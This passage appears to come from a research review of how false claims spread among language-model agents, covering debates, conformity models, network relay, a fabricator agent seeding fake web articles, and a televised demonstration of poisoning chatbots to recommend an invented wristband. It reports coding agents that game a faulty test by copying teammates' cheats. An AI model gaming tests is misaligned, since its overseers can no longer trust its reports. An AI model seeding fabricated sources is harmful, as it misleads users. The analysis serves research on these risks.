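The misinformed agent's vote decides the result only when the two uninformed agents split, which happens 32% of the time. The same kind of calculation gives a group accuracy of 90% with no misinformed agents, 43% with two and 22% with three. Misleading one agent lowers its own accuracy by 50 points but the group's by only 16. This effect, called dilution, occurs without any discussion or correction among the agents.

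A debate with one misinformed member may therefore stay 74% accurate even if discussion adds nothing. To measure what discussion adds, Becker and colleagues compared every debate with an exposure-matched baseline. They had the same model answer the question three separate times, showed it the false passage in as many of those runs as there were misinformed members in the debate, and combined the answers by majority vote. If no answer had a majority, they used the first one. Votes had no majority on 23% to 58% of the open-ended factual questions, so the comparison is rougher for those questions.

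The baseline does not depend on the independence assumed in the worked example, where three uninformed agents do ten points better than one. Becker and colleagues measured a smaller change, between −2 and +4 points, presumably because copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions.

The table shows debate accuracy under voting minus baseline accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Questions | None misinformed | One of three | Two of three | All three |
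|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Factual | −2 | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| GLM-4.7 | Factual | +2 | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| GPT-OSS | Factual | +2 | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| Llama 3.3 | Moral | +1 | −7 | +21 | +11 |
| GLM-4.7 | Moral | −1 | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| GPT-OSS | Moral | +2 | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| Llama 3.3 | WinoGrande | −2 | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| GLM-4.7 | WinoGrande | +3 | −2 | +14 | +5 |
| GPT-OSS | WinoGrande | +4 | −6 | +12 | +10 |

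With one misinformed agent, debate never did significantly better than a vote without discussion, and it often did worse. Two of these losses remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons (GPT-OSS on moral questions and Llama on WinoGrande). The losses were larger under "consensus", where the last speaker's answer decides, and reached 15 to 20 points on moral questions. The vote included the same false material, so the extra errors come from the discussion. A false claim can therefore spread through conversation even when no agent is trying to spread it.

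Debate usually helped groups with two or three misinformed agents. The false passages did not mislead every agent that read them, so even a fully misinformed group often had a member with the right answer, and right answers seem to have spread more easily than wrong ones. On WinoGrande, one agent with a true passage helped a group 48% to 81% as much as three did, while one misinformed agent did only 25% to 28% as much damage as three. Still, three misinformed agents scored 16 to 45 points lower after debate than a single uninformed agent.

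### Why other agents adopt the false answer

On moral questions, the share of uninformed agents giving the wrong answer rose from 16% in the first turn to 26–31% in the third. Among misinformed agents, the share fell from 53–64% to 31–47% over the same turns. As in the 2024 group chat, the two groups influenced each other.

Becker and colleagues then asked whether misinformed agents were unusually convincing. They looked at uninformed agents that disagreed with another agent in one turn and checked whether they had adopted its answer by the next. On moral questions, they adopted a misinformed agent's answer 20% to 25% of the time, but another uninformed agent's answer about half the time. The misinformed agent still gained more converts overall, which Becker and colleagues attribute to its more frequent disagreement and not to greater persuasiveness. It differed from a given peer in 50% to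 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent.

The data support the claim about dissent better than the claim about persuasiveness. An uninformed dissenter usually has the right answer, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison mixes the effect of the passage with the effect of being right. A fairer comparison would pair misinformed agents with uninformed agents that favour the same wrong answer. Between the second and third turns, there was no longer a clear gap between misinformed agents and uninformed dissenters, but the estimates for misinformed agents ranged from 33 points below uninformed dissenters to 20 points above them, and some rested on only 29 cases.

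Speaking order also mattered. Uninformed agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent in the first turn adopted its answer by the second turn in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first. Part of this gap probably comes from how the cases are counted. When the misinformed agent speaks first, the second and third speakers see its answer before giving their own. Those that accept it immediately never count as disagreeing, so the count includes only agents that have already rejected it once. When the misinformed agent speaks last, the others give their first answers before seeing its answer. Under "consensus", though, speaking last does give the misinformed agent an advantage.

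These debates included arguments even though they had no advocates, because the prompt instructs any agent that disagrees with the current solution to explain why and propose a better one. A misinformed agent that follows this instruction will give its peers the false reason it has just read. Experimenters can test whether agents converge without any reasons only if they let the agents see nothing but one another's choices.

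### Agreement without arguments

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) first described an experiment of this kind. *Science Advances* published the paper in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, and Öz reported on the experiment for ScienceAlert in August 2026 in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

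Each agent starts with one of two arbitrary options. One at a time, agents see a list of everyone's current choices and choose again. They have no memory of earlier rounds, nobody tells them to agree, and they exchange no reasons. For nearly all the models tested, the chance of picking the first option fits a simple curve:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

Here $m$ is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, and $\beta$ is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. Suppose 60% of the group hold the first option, so that $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 0$, the next agent picks that option 50% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the next agent picks it about 60% of the time, which keeps the majority roughly where it is. With $\beta = 2$, the figure is 69%, and the majority tends to grow.

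A group needs a stronger majority force to reach full agreement in a reasonable time. The force must be about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models the force also weakens as groups grow. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could reliably agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size they tried. These are old models, and the options were meaningless, so the agents had no knowledge that could have kept them from following the majority.

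De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of real positions. The models had leanings on these, so the formula gains a bias $h$ towards one side:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents that started evenly split between gender self-identification and biological sex classification consistently settled on self-identification. When 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, almost every group settled on that. Choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups settled on renewables whatever the starting split. For Gemma, more than 60% of the pairs had a bias weak enough, relative to the majority force, for a group to stay in agreement on the option it was biased against. With $\beta = 3$,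 the formula implies that a large group can remain stuck on its less favoured option even if each member would pick the favoured one up to 93% of the time when the others are evenly split.

Neither experiment tested false claims, because the options had no correct answer. If the same formula held for facts, firm knowledge would presumably act like a large bias, and groups would be easiest to mislead about things their members barely know. This kind of conformity also requires many agents to hold the false answer already. It could help a claim reach the rest of a group or remain widespread, but it does little to explain how one misinformed agent in a group of three gets a second agent to accept the claim.

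### Spread by example

A single example can be enough to spread bad conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit particular tests and to report a task they could not complete. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

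Cheating is a behavior, so an agent can copy a teammate's cheating code without believing anything false. Copying it also helps the agent pass a test that it could not pass without cheating, whereas adopting the false claim that Kenny Lofton played football has no such benefit. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would adopt a false fact.

Vaid also tested persuasion separately. When the record had no labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing the cheat alone, and 53 of 84 did so when the cheater also endorsed it in the team chat. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed an effect of ten percentage points in either direction, but the cheat clearly did not need the endorsement to spread. Messages could have a large effect when they contained relevant information. An honest agent's warning that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number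 of cheaters to 18 of 84.

Vaid offers two explanations. The record may act as permission, since agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. The record may also show agents how to cheat, which would explain why 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. The permission explanation is closer to the spread of a false claim, because an "accepted" label falsely indicates to other agents that the group allows such code.

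The effect of seeing another agent cheat depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 gpt-5.6-luna agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, compared with 2% of those without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

### The case for asymmetric persuasion

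Another study of group opinion does attribute convergence to persuasion. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents discuss in random pairs whether the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship once its crew has replaced every part. In each pair, one agent argued for its opinion. The other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, and moved by at most one step on a seven-point scale. Groups running on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B usually came to agree with the statement they were discussing, whether it described the ship as the same or as different.

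Cau and colleagues first attributed this to agreeableness and sycophancy, the tendency to tell others what they want to hear. In the published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), they attribute it to "a structured and asymmetric persuasion process". Mistral agents accepted an argument more than 60% of the time when their partner agreed with the statement more than they did, but as little as 20% of the time when their partner agreed with it less. An agent that gave in to its partner would have accepted both kinds of argument equally often.

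This is good evidence against simple deference. The revised manuscript by Cau and colleagues also offers a second, less convincing argument. They simulated agents that always accept their partner's view and report that most ended up strongly disagreeing, which the real agents never did. But agents that start evenly spread over the scale and each step towards a random partner should gather near the middle, so this simulation probably has an asymmetry of its own.

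Ruling out deference also doesn't show that the arguments changed the agents' opinions. Agents are told to give an argument in every exchange, and there is no condition in which they see only their partner's opinion. The same asymmetry would appear if the models tended to agree with any statement they were shown. About a fifth of the arguments contained logical fallacies, and agents changed their opinion after 54% to 79% of the fallacious ones, but showing whether the fallacies helped would require the rate after sound arguments.

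Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the forces that shift agents' opinions. They had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics for five rounds, then fitted a statistical model of several forces, including the partner's opinion, the language model's own default position and a tendency to agree with any statement. In most of the six language models, the default position had the largest effect and the partner's opinion the second largest. The tendency to agree was usually weaker and varied a lot between models. Two agents can therefore end up agreeing because both return to the same default, without either convincing the other. This pull toward the default would work against a false claim wherever the model's default is the truth.

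### Intent, style and supporting content

The studies seem to disagree partly because "persuasion" can mean three things, and different experiments varied different ones. It can mean that an agent intends to change another's mind, that a message has a persuasive style, or that the message contains something that supports the claim.

| Experiment | Intent to persuade | Persuasive style | Supporting content |
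|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, single agents | None | Varied (plain or one of eight styles) | Varied (true or false, relevant or irrelevant) |
| Becker and colleagues, debates | None | Plain passages only | Present in every debate |
| De Marzo and colleagues, both studies | None | None | None; only the number of agents on each side varied |
| Vaid | Varied (endorsement or none) | Not varied | Working code, with varying labels |
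| Cau and colleagues | Present in every exchange | Not varied | Present in every exchange |

False claims can spread without any agent intending to persuade. False answers spread in debates where no agent had a reason to promote them, and an endorsement did not measurably increase the spread of cheating. Style has a small effect in the experiments that isolate it. Cau and colleagues' result does not conflict with either finding, since they never removed the intent or changed the style.

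Supporting content matters much more. Single agents' accuracy changed by 20 to 44 points depending on whether a relevant passage was true or false. In the 2024 test, invented evidence made Vicuna much more likely to accept a false claim. But agents don't always need supporting content, since Gemma nearly always accepted a bare claim in the same test.

It is therefore too strong to say that false claims need persuasion to spread. How much the reasons contribute in an ordinary discussion is not yet known. Researchers could measure this by repeating Becker and colleagues' debates with one change, having the same misinformed agents post either their answer alone or their answer with an explanation.

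## How false claims travel through a network and outlast their source

To spread through a network, a false claim needs relay as well as adoption: ordinary agents that have adopted the claim must pass it on to others, who adopt it in turn. If a source agent tells nine others that Kenny Lofton played football and all nine accept it but none repeats it, the claim still depends entirely on its source. Relay can carry the claim to agents the source never contacts and keep it in circulation after the source has gone.

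Agents that adopt a false claim don't always pass it on. Huang and colleagues found that agents whose private answer was false endorsed it in only 34% of their public messages. Suppose an agent has four listeners who haven't heard the claim, passes it on with that probability, and convinces each listener half the time. It then produces 4 × 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.68 new adopters on average. At that rate the claim eventually dies out, but if the average is above one, it can keep spreading until it runs out of listeners. Agents usually send more than one message, which raises the average.

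Most experiments measure only whether agents adopt a false claim. In the 2024 group chat, for example, every agent heard the altered agent directly, so nobody can tell how many would have adopted the claim if they had heard it only from an ordinary agent.

### An averaging model

A small calculation gives an idea of how much relay can add. Five agents each hold an opinion between 0 (the claim is false) and 1 (the claim is true). Four ordinary agents start at 0, and the source always stays at 1. In each round, every ordinary agent replaces its opinion with the average of all five, including its own. The four ordinary agents always agree with one another, so one number $x$ describes them all:

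$$x_{t+1} = \frac{4x_t + 1}{5}$$

Their opinion rises to 0.20, 0.36 and 0.49 over the first three rounds. It reaches 0.89 after ten rounds and keeps approaching 1, even though the source has offered nothing new since the first round.

Relay accounts for most of this rise. If the ordinary agents kept telling one another their original view, 0, whatever they had come to think, the formula would be $x_{t+1} = (x_t + 1)/5$, and their opinion would never pass 0.25. It rises from there to 1 because the agents count one another's changed opinions as further support for the claim.

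Now suppose that each agent keeps 20% of the weight on its first opinion and averages as before with the other 80%:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times \frac{4x_t + 1}{5}$$

The group now settles at 0.44. With 50% of the weight on the first opinion, it settles at 0.17. Agents can therefore give one another's opinions considerable weight without converging on the source's opinion.

The model also predicts what happens when the source leaves. Agents with no attachment to their first opinion keep their current one, because they are averaging identical numbers. If the source leaves after three rounds, they stay at 0.49 indefinitely. For agents with the 20% attachment, the opinion shrinks by a fifth each round, falling from 0.44 to 0.15 in five rounds.

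Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply a general version of this model to language-model agents. Researchers who study human groups know it as the Friedkin–Johnsen model:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

Here $b_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion in round $t$, $s_i$ is its first opinion, and $\gamma_i$ is the weight it keeps on that first opinion. The agent gives a share $\alpha_i$ of the remaining weight to its current opinion and divides the rest among its neighbours according to the weights $w_{ij}$. In the example above, $\gamma$ is 0 or 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and each of the other four agents gets a weight of 0.25.

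If the other agents have no attachment to their first opinions, a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually persuades every agent connected to it. A poor reputation only slows this down, because the others give its opinion less weight. Abedini stressed in *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a press release on the German science news service idw, that such an agent uses only the normal message channels and doesn't change anyone else's instructions.

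To test this on real agents, Abedini and colleagues ran ten-round discussions in groups of four, six or eight. One agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer, and every agent reported a probability for each option after each round. The formula, fitted to these reports, accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the set of questions. When fitted to only the first seven rounds, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. But opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round seven might have done nearly as well.

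### Where the source sits

In a star network, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which receive messages only from it. In the averaging model with 20% attachment, the results differ considerably between a source at the centre and one at the edge. Abedini and colleagues found the same order between the two positions in groups of six, averaged over six models.

| Position of the source | Averaging model: mean opinion of the four ordinary agents | Experiment: share of correct answers the source overturned |
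|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.67 | 65% |
| Everyone hears everyone | 0.44 | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 0.23 | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order is comparable. When the source is at the centre, the ordinary agents hear only the source, because they can't hear one another. A source at the edge can reach the others only if the central agent relays the claim, and the central agent also hears everyone who disagrees.

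An earlier experiment seemed to show instead that more connected networks are more vulnerable. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the Yu and Wang who built the network of invented products) also placed one misleading agent among five ordinary ones, all running on GPT-4o-mini. They drew this conclusion after testing five networks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the ordinary agents after ten rounds.

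| Network | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.2 | 65.4 | 83.7 |
| Ring | 78.2 | 61.4 | 83.9 |
| Tree | 75.0 | 57.5 | 83.0 |
| Star | 66.8 | 53.5 | 84.8 |
| Everyone connected | 80.4 | 58.3 | 85.8 |

The figures don't fit that conclusion very well. The fully connected network has the most links, but it did better than the ring and the tree on facts, and better than every other network on mathematics.

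The position of the source explains more. *NetSafe* reports a standard score for how central the misleading agent is in each network. The scores match those of an agent at the end of the chain, at the root of the tree and at the centre of the star. The chain may look safe simply because its source had only one neighbour. The scores for the "star" match a network whose outer agents are also linked in a ring, so it isn't a plain star. A fair comparison of shapes would move the source within each network, as Abedini and colleagues did with their star.

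The kind of question affected accuracy at least as much as the network did. Averaged over the five networks, accuracy fell by 18.2% between the first and last round on facts, 7.4% on common sense and 3.2% on mathematics. GPT-4o-mini can redo a calculation, but it can't work out a fact it doesn't remember. The differences between networks on mathematics amount to about three questions out of 113.

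Prejudiced statements hardly spread in these networks. Ordinary agents still recognised at least 99.8% of them as biased in the final round, even when an agent argued that they weren't. But the agents were asked whether each statement was biased, which made them warier than a question about someone's occupation would.

In the experiment with 540 invented claims, network shape made little difference to final acceptance for most models. Yu and colleagues compared a fully connected network, a tree and two separate communities. For nine of their ten models, acceptance differed by less than five percentage points across the three. The exception was Claude Opus 5, for which acceptance was 47% in the fully connected network and 34% in the two communities.

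All agents in that network can search the same simulated web, so they can find the source's articles even if none of its messages reach them. This is why the finding doesn't contradict the results on stars. Restricting who can message whom gives little protection if everyone reads the same pages.

### Direct and relayed messages

Measuring how agents relay messages requires a record of where each agent got each message. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports on 4,400 simulations with such a record. Each had 18 to 42 agents, with connections copied from small parts of Twitter's follower network. For ten rounds, the agents read a feed and could post, comment, repost or like. One source argued for a policy statement, and in half of the runs a second source argued against it.

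After every round, the researchers put a seven-option question to each ordinary agent and turned the probabilities of the options into an opinion between 0 and 1. They also counted how often the agent had seen something the source wrote (direct exposure) and how often it had seen the source's position from another ordinary agent on that side (relayed exposure). They then estimated how far the opinion moved per exposure:

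$$\Delta b = a + \beta_{\text{direct}}\, n_{\text{direct}} + \beta_{\text{relayed}}\, n_{\text{relayed}} + \varepsilon$$

The table gives the range of these estimates over four models. With two sources, each source has its own pair of counts.

| Exposure | One source | Two sources: the one in favour | Two sources: the one against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.0007 to +0.0007 | +0.0025 to +0.0055 | −0.0037 to −0.0069 |
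| Relayed | −0.0005 to +0.0001 | −0.0003 to +0.0005 | −0.0004 to −0.0053 |

With two sources, direct messages had a clear effect. An agent saw about 50 from each side, which adds up to a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the source in favour and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the source against. Relayed messages from the side against also moved opinions in all four models, but by only 0.015 to 0.053 in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unusual in that a single relayed message against the statement moved its agents about as much as a direct one. Relayed messages in favour had a measurable effect in two models. These are associations, since exposure was not randomly assigned.

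With one source, the estimates are practically zero, but in four of the five networks, 69% to 83% of the agents shifted their opinions towards the source by at least 0.1. The two results are compatible because the estimates compare agents that saw more messages with agents that saw fewer. Any influence that moves everyone equally ends up in the constant $a$. The researchers also set each agent's starting opinion by its closeness to the source, from 0.1 for the farthest to 0.9 for the closest. The agents that heard the source most often therefore had the least room to move.

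So the near-zero estimates don't show that a lone source has no influence. Brockers and colleagues found that some models tend to agree with whatever statement they are discussing, so the overall shift doesn't show that the source caused it either.

The starting opinions also make it hard to tell how network density affects persuasion. In the densest network, nearly all agents agreed with the statement from the start. Only 22% to 52% of agents in that network moved towards a single source, and the researchers conclude that density weakens one-sided persuasion. With two sources, starting opinions were more balanced, and more agents moved towards the source in favour of the statement in the densest network than in the others.

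Agents rarely said they had changed their minds. Only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal, and about 12% softened an earlier position. Most echoed the source's style of argument without taking a clear new position. This fits what Huang and colleagues found. Someone monitoring only the text of a discussion would miss much of the shift and have trouble identifying which agents might relay the claim next.

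These findings all concern policy opinions, which have no correct answer. When two sources competed, opinions tended to end near the model's own default view. If the claim is about a well-known fact, that default is usually true and would work against a false claim. A model has no default view of an invented product, beyond a general tendency to treat unfamiliar things as doubtful.

### Invented claims on a shared web

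Yu and colleagues tested that case with their 540 invented claims. Each trial has one fabricator and five ordinary agents. The fabricator starts by sending a message and publishing an article on a simulated web of ordinary background pages, none of which mentions the invented thing. Ten rounds follow, each with four steps:

1. Every agent searches the web using the claim itself as the query and sees the top three results.
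2. It accepts the claim, rejects it or says it is uncertain, and sends its neighbours a message of up to 30 words.
3. It rewrites its private memory, a note of up to 300 words that only it can read.
4. If it accepts the claim, it publishes an article of its own in support.

The fourth step lets claims pass from one agent to another, because the next agent to search may find that article. The table shows the results as percentages. The last column comes from a follow-up question about 260 of the claims.

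| Model | Accepts when asked directly | Accepts after ten rounds (average of three networks) | Recommends the invented item afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.1 | 85.0 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.2 | 90.0 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 94.5 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0 | 91.2 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 67.5 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0 | 68.7 | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 35.1 | 15.6 |
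| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 39.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 50.4 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 88.1 | 65.0 |

After ten rounds, acceptance in the individual networks ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%. Larger models within a family were not reliably more resistant. Among the three smaller Qwen models, the larger the model, the easier it was to mislead, perhaps because an invented item fits more easily into a larger body of knowledge.

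The Qwen models accepted 97.8% of the most plausible claims, such as one about a new Xiaomi fitness band, and 82.4% of those that Yu and colleagues class as impossible. But some of the "impossible" claims are easier to accept than that label suggests. One is about a 2024 paper that identified the largest prime number and claimed that none exists above it. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, but a paper could still wrongly claim to have found one, and an agent that accepts the claim may only be accepting that such a paper exists.

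### How much of this is relay?

The rise from a few per cent to 85% or more came mostly from web search, at least for Qwen3 8B, the only model on which Yu and colleagues tested the system's parts separately. When agents could only search the web, 85.0% accepted the claim. With messages alone, 27.5% did, and with memory alone, 6.6%. With all three, 84.4% accepted it, so messages and memory added nothing to the effect of search.

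Articles by ordinary agents also added very little. When only the fabricator could publish, acceptance was still 83.1%. In another test, the model saw ten search results and answered once, without any interaction. Acceptance was 88.1% with just one fabricated page among the ten, and at least 98.0% with five or more.

These results should therefore be compared with those of an agent that has read the same false page on its own, like the exposure-matched baseline that Becker and colleagues used for debates. By that comparison, the network made almost no difference for this model. Agents adopted the claim on a large scale and certainly relayed it, but adoption would have been nearly as high without the relay.

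Relay may matter more for careful models. Yu and colleagues describe a trial in which it may have decided the outcome. An agent running on GPT-5.5 considered the claim that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. It found one article on the product and two pages on other Xiaomi bands, and answered that the independent evidence was insufficient. A round later, its search returned three articles about the Rowan, one by the fabricator and two by other ordinary agents that had accepted the claim. A neighbour also told it the claim was true. The agent then accepted the claim and published a fourth article.

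A trial with Claude Sonnet 5 and an invented Amazon division, Project Bindweed, ended the same way, apparently without any agent relaying the claim. An ordinary agent was uncertain at first because only one source named the division. In the next round it found two sources, called them independent and changed its answer. But the fabricator publishes a new article every round, which accounts for both sources. The fabricator was also the only neighbour telling the agent the claim was true.

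Asking for a second source is normally a good habit, but it failed here because the agents counted articles without establishing where they came from. In the Rowan trial, other agents had rewritten the fabricator's story, and in the Bindweed trial, the fabricator had repeated itself. Agents in the averaging model make the same mistake when they count one another's changed opinions as new support. Two trials chosen as illustrations can't show how often this happens. Yu and colleagues also didn't switch off publishing for the stronger models.

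Acceptance also depended on which model wrote the first article. In the fully connected network, 47.2% of Claude Opus 5 agents accepted the claim when Opus 5 wrote the article, but only 10.0% did when the much smaller Qwen3 8B wrote it. For GPT-5.5, the share fell from 52.3% with its own articles to 30.6% with Qwen's. The results for Qwen's articles come from a sample of 100 claims, but the gaps are too large to be chance. Stronger models may write more convincing articles, or agents may find text in their own style more credible. Llama 3.1 8B agents accepted more claims from Qwen than from their own model, which fits the first explanation better if Qwen is the better writer.

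### After the source withdraws

To test persistence, Yu and colleagues stopped the fabricator after round 4 and let the five ordinary agents continue. Between rounds 5 and 10, acceptance changed by no more than 0.8 points for any group of claims in either model. Qwen3 8B accepted 95.5% of the most plausible claims in both rounds, while Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance of the implausible but coherent claims went from 50.5% to 49.8%. When the fabricator stayed active, final acceptance was at most 2.6 points higher, so nearly all of its effect came in the first few rounds.

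The claims clearly outlasted their source's activity, but this doesn't show whether the agents' beliefs would have outlasted the source's articles. After the fabricator was gone, up to five copies of its argument stayed on the web, along with whatever the ordinary agents had added, and every agent searched for the claim again in every round. In the averaging model, each article is equivalent to an agent that stays in the network with a fixed belief.

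Deleting the articles while leaving the agents' memories intact would separate the effects of the two. The tests on Qwen3 8B suggest that the articles have the larger effect, since search alone produced as much acceptance as everything together. The MANBENCH results also support this, because most models recovered some of their correct answers when they had only their own notes to go on. But the notes in Yu and colleagues' system record the agent's conclusion and the titles it has read, so the agent could keep accepting a claim for a while after the articles are deleted. The retrieval test in the 2024 experiment had already shown that a saved conversation can mislead an agent about as well as a live one.

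The withdrawal test used only two small models. Yu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan and colleagues (2026) in which agents had to work out where objects had been moved. False testimony again persisted among honest agents after the deceiver had left, so the effect isn't confined to agents with a shared web.

### One-sided evidence

In the main design, an agent that accepts a claim publishes an article, while one that rejects it or is uncertain publishes nothing, so every article the agents add to the web supports the claim. This suggests that the imbalance keeps acceptance high, and that the claim would fade if doubters could publish too.

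Yu and colleagues checked this with Qwen3 8B.

| Who may publish, apart from the fabricator | Acceptance after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Agents that accept the claim | 84.4% |
| No one | 83.1% |
| All agents, whatever their stance | 80.4% |

Letting doubters publish lowered acceptance by only four points. For this model, then, the one-sided rule explains little of the result.

But the test put doubters at a disadvantage. Most Qwen agents accepted the claim, so there were few doubters. The printed instructions for articles tell every agent to state the claim directly, support it with relevant details, and avoid opening by accepting or rejecting it, which makes a refutation awkward to write. The search tool also picks the passage of a long page that best matches the wording of the claim. In a refutation, that is likely to be the sentence that repeats the claim, so a reader of the search results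 might miss the objection. Articles written specifically as refutations did much better when Yu and colleagues added them to the web, although some agents still accepted the claim.

The rule might matter far more for the Claude models. More than half of their agents did not accept the claims, and in the main design those agents could not publish their doubts on the web. The stored articles in such a network would badly misrepresent what the agents thought. Nobody has tested whether letting these agents publish would change more of the other agents' minds.

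### From acceptance to recommendation

An agent may accept a claim when asked about it but still not use it. To test for this, Yu and colleagues asked each ordinary agent for three recommendations after the ten rounds. One false claim was that the South Korean pop group IVE had added a member named Sohwa, so they asked the agents to name three members worth following. The question didn't mention Sohwa.

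The invented item appeared in 15% to 76% of answers, depending on the model. Letting agents search again before answering lowered these rates only slightly, to between 13% and 73%. When agents included the invented item, they put it first 65% to 92% of the time, compared with a third if the order were random. This isn't very surprising, since they had discussed only that item for ten rounds. Every model recommended invented items less often than it had accepted claims, though the recommendation test covered only about half of the claims.

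Something similar has happened on the real web. On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed an investigation into generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of publishing material so that AI assistants will repeat it. An industry insider working with the broadcaster invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9. Its advertised features included "quantum-entanglement sensors" and a "black hole-level battery life", according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), and a blood glucose monitor that works without breaking the skin, according to China Daily.

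The insider used a program that anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes how the program produced reviews by nonexistent customers and experts. Within hours, a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband, and three days later several assistants were. This took little more than ten articles, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026).

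The broadcast was a demonstration, not an experiment. It did not name the first chatbot, and accounts of it don't include how many questions the team asked or how often the assistants left out the wristband. Nothing indicates that any assistant got the claim from another. They seem to have found the same articles on the web and adopted the claim without relaying it to each other, much like the Qwen agents that could only search.

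The business has carried on since. In June, the Beijing Youth Daily reported in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) that the exposure had made more people aware of it. Lian Yunbo, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told the newspaper that a claim is more likely to look like consensus in a model's answer if it is repeated often, neatly formatted and apparently backed by many sources. He compared the method to giving the model a doctored reading room, and doubted that the model forms a belief the way a person would. A shopper who checked one assistant's advice against another's would have gained little, since both had drawn on the same doctored material.

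## False claims between agents that bargain

Agents that buy and sell for different people can gain from each other's mistakes, unlike the ordinary agents in the debates and group chats described so far. If a seller's agent convinces a buyer's agent that a used phone has a new battery, or that someone else has already offered more, the seller gets a better price. The buyer's agent therefore has a reason to doubt what the seller's agent says.

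Agents already trade like this on a small scale. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Deal, a week in December 2025 when about seventy people at Anthropic let Claude agents bargain for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the participants then exchanged the goods.

### Cheap talk

Economists' standard model of how much a listener should believe in such a situation is called cheap talk. Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be verified, such as "My client can't go above $500." As *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) explains, the sender also can't commit in advance to telling the truth, which separates cheap talk from Bayesian persuasion, economists' other main model of strategic communication.

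In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can carry information if the two sides' interests partly agree. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses their theory to test the honesty of language-model advisers, summarises the result as "coarse partitions". The sender can credibly give a broad range that contains the truth, but not an exact figure.

Suppose that a supplier's agent knows what share $\theta$ of a shop's customers will want a new product. Any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The shop's agent orders enough for a share $a$. The shop wants $a$ to equal $\theta$, while the supplier wants the order to be 0.1 too high. Both have quadratic losses:

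$$L_{\text{shop}} = (a-\theta)^2, \qquad L_{\text{supplier}} = (a-\theta-0.1)^2$$

Exact figures can't stay credible. If the shop believed them, the supplier would add 0.1 to each, and if the shop learned to subtract 0.1, the supplier would start adding 0.2.

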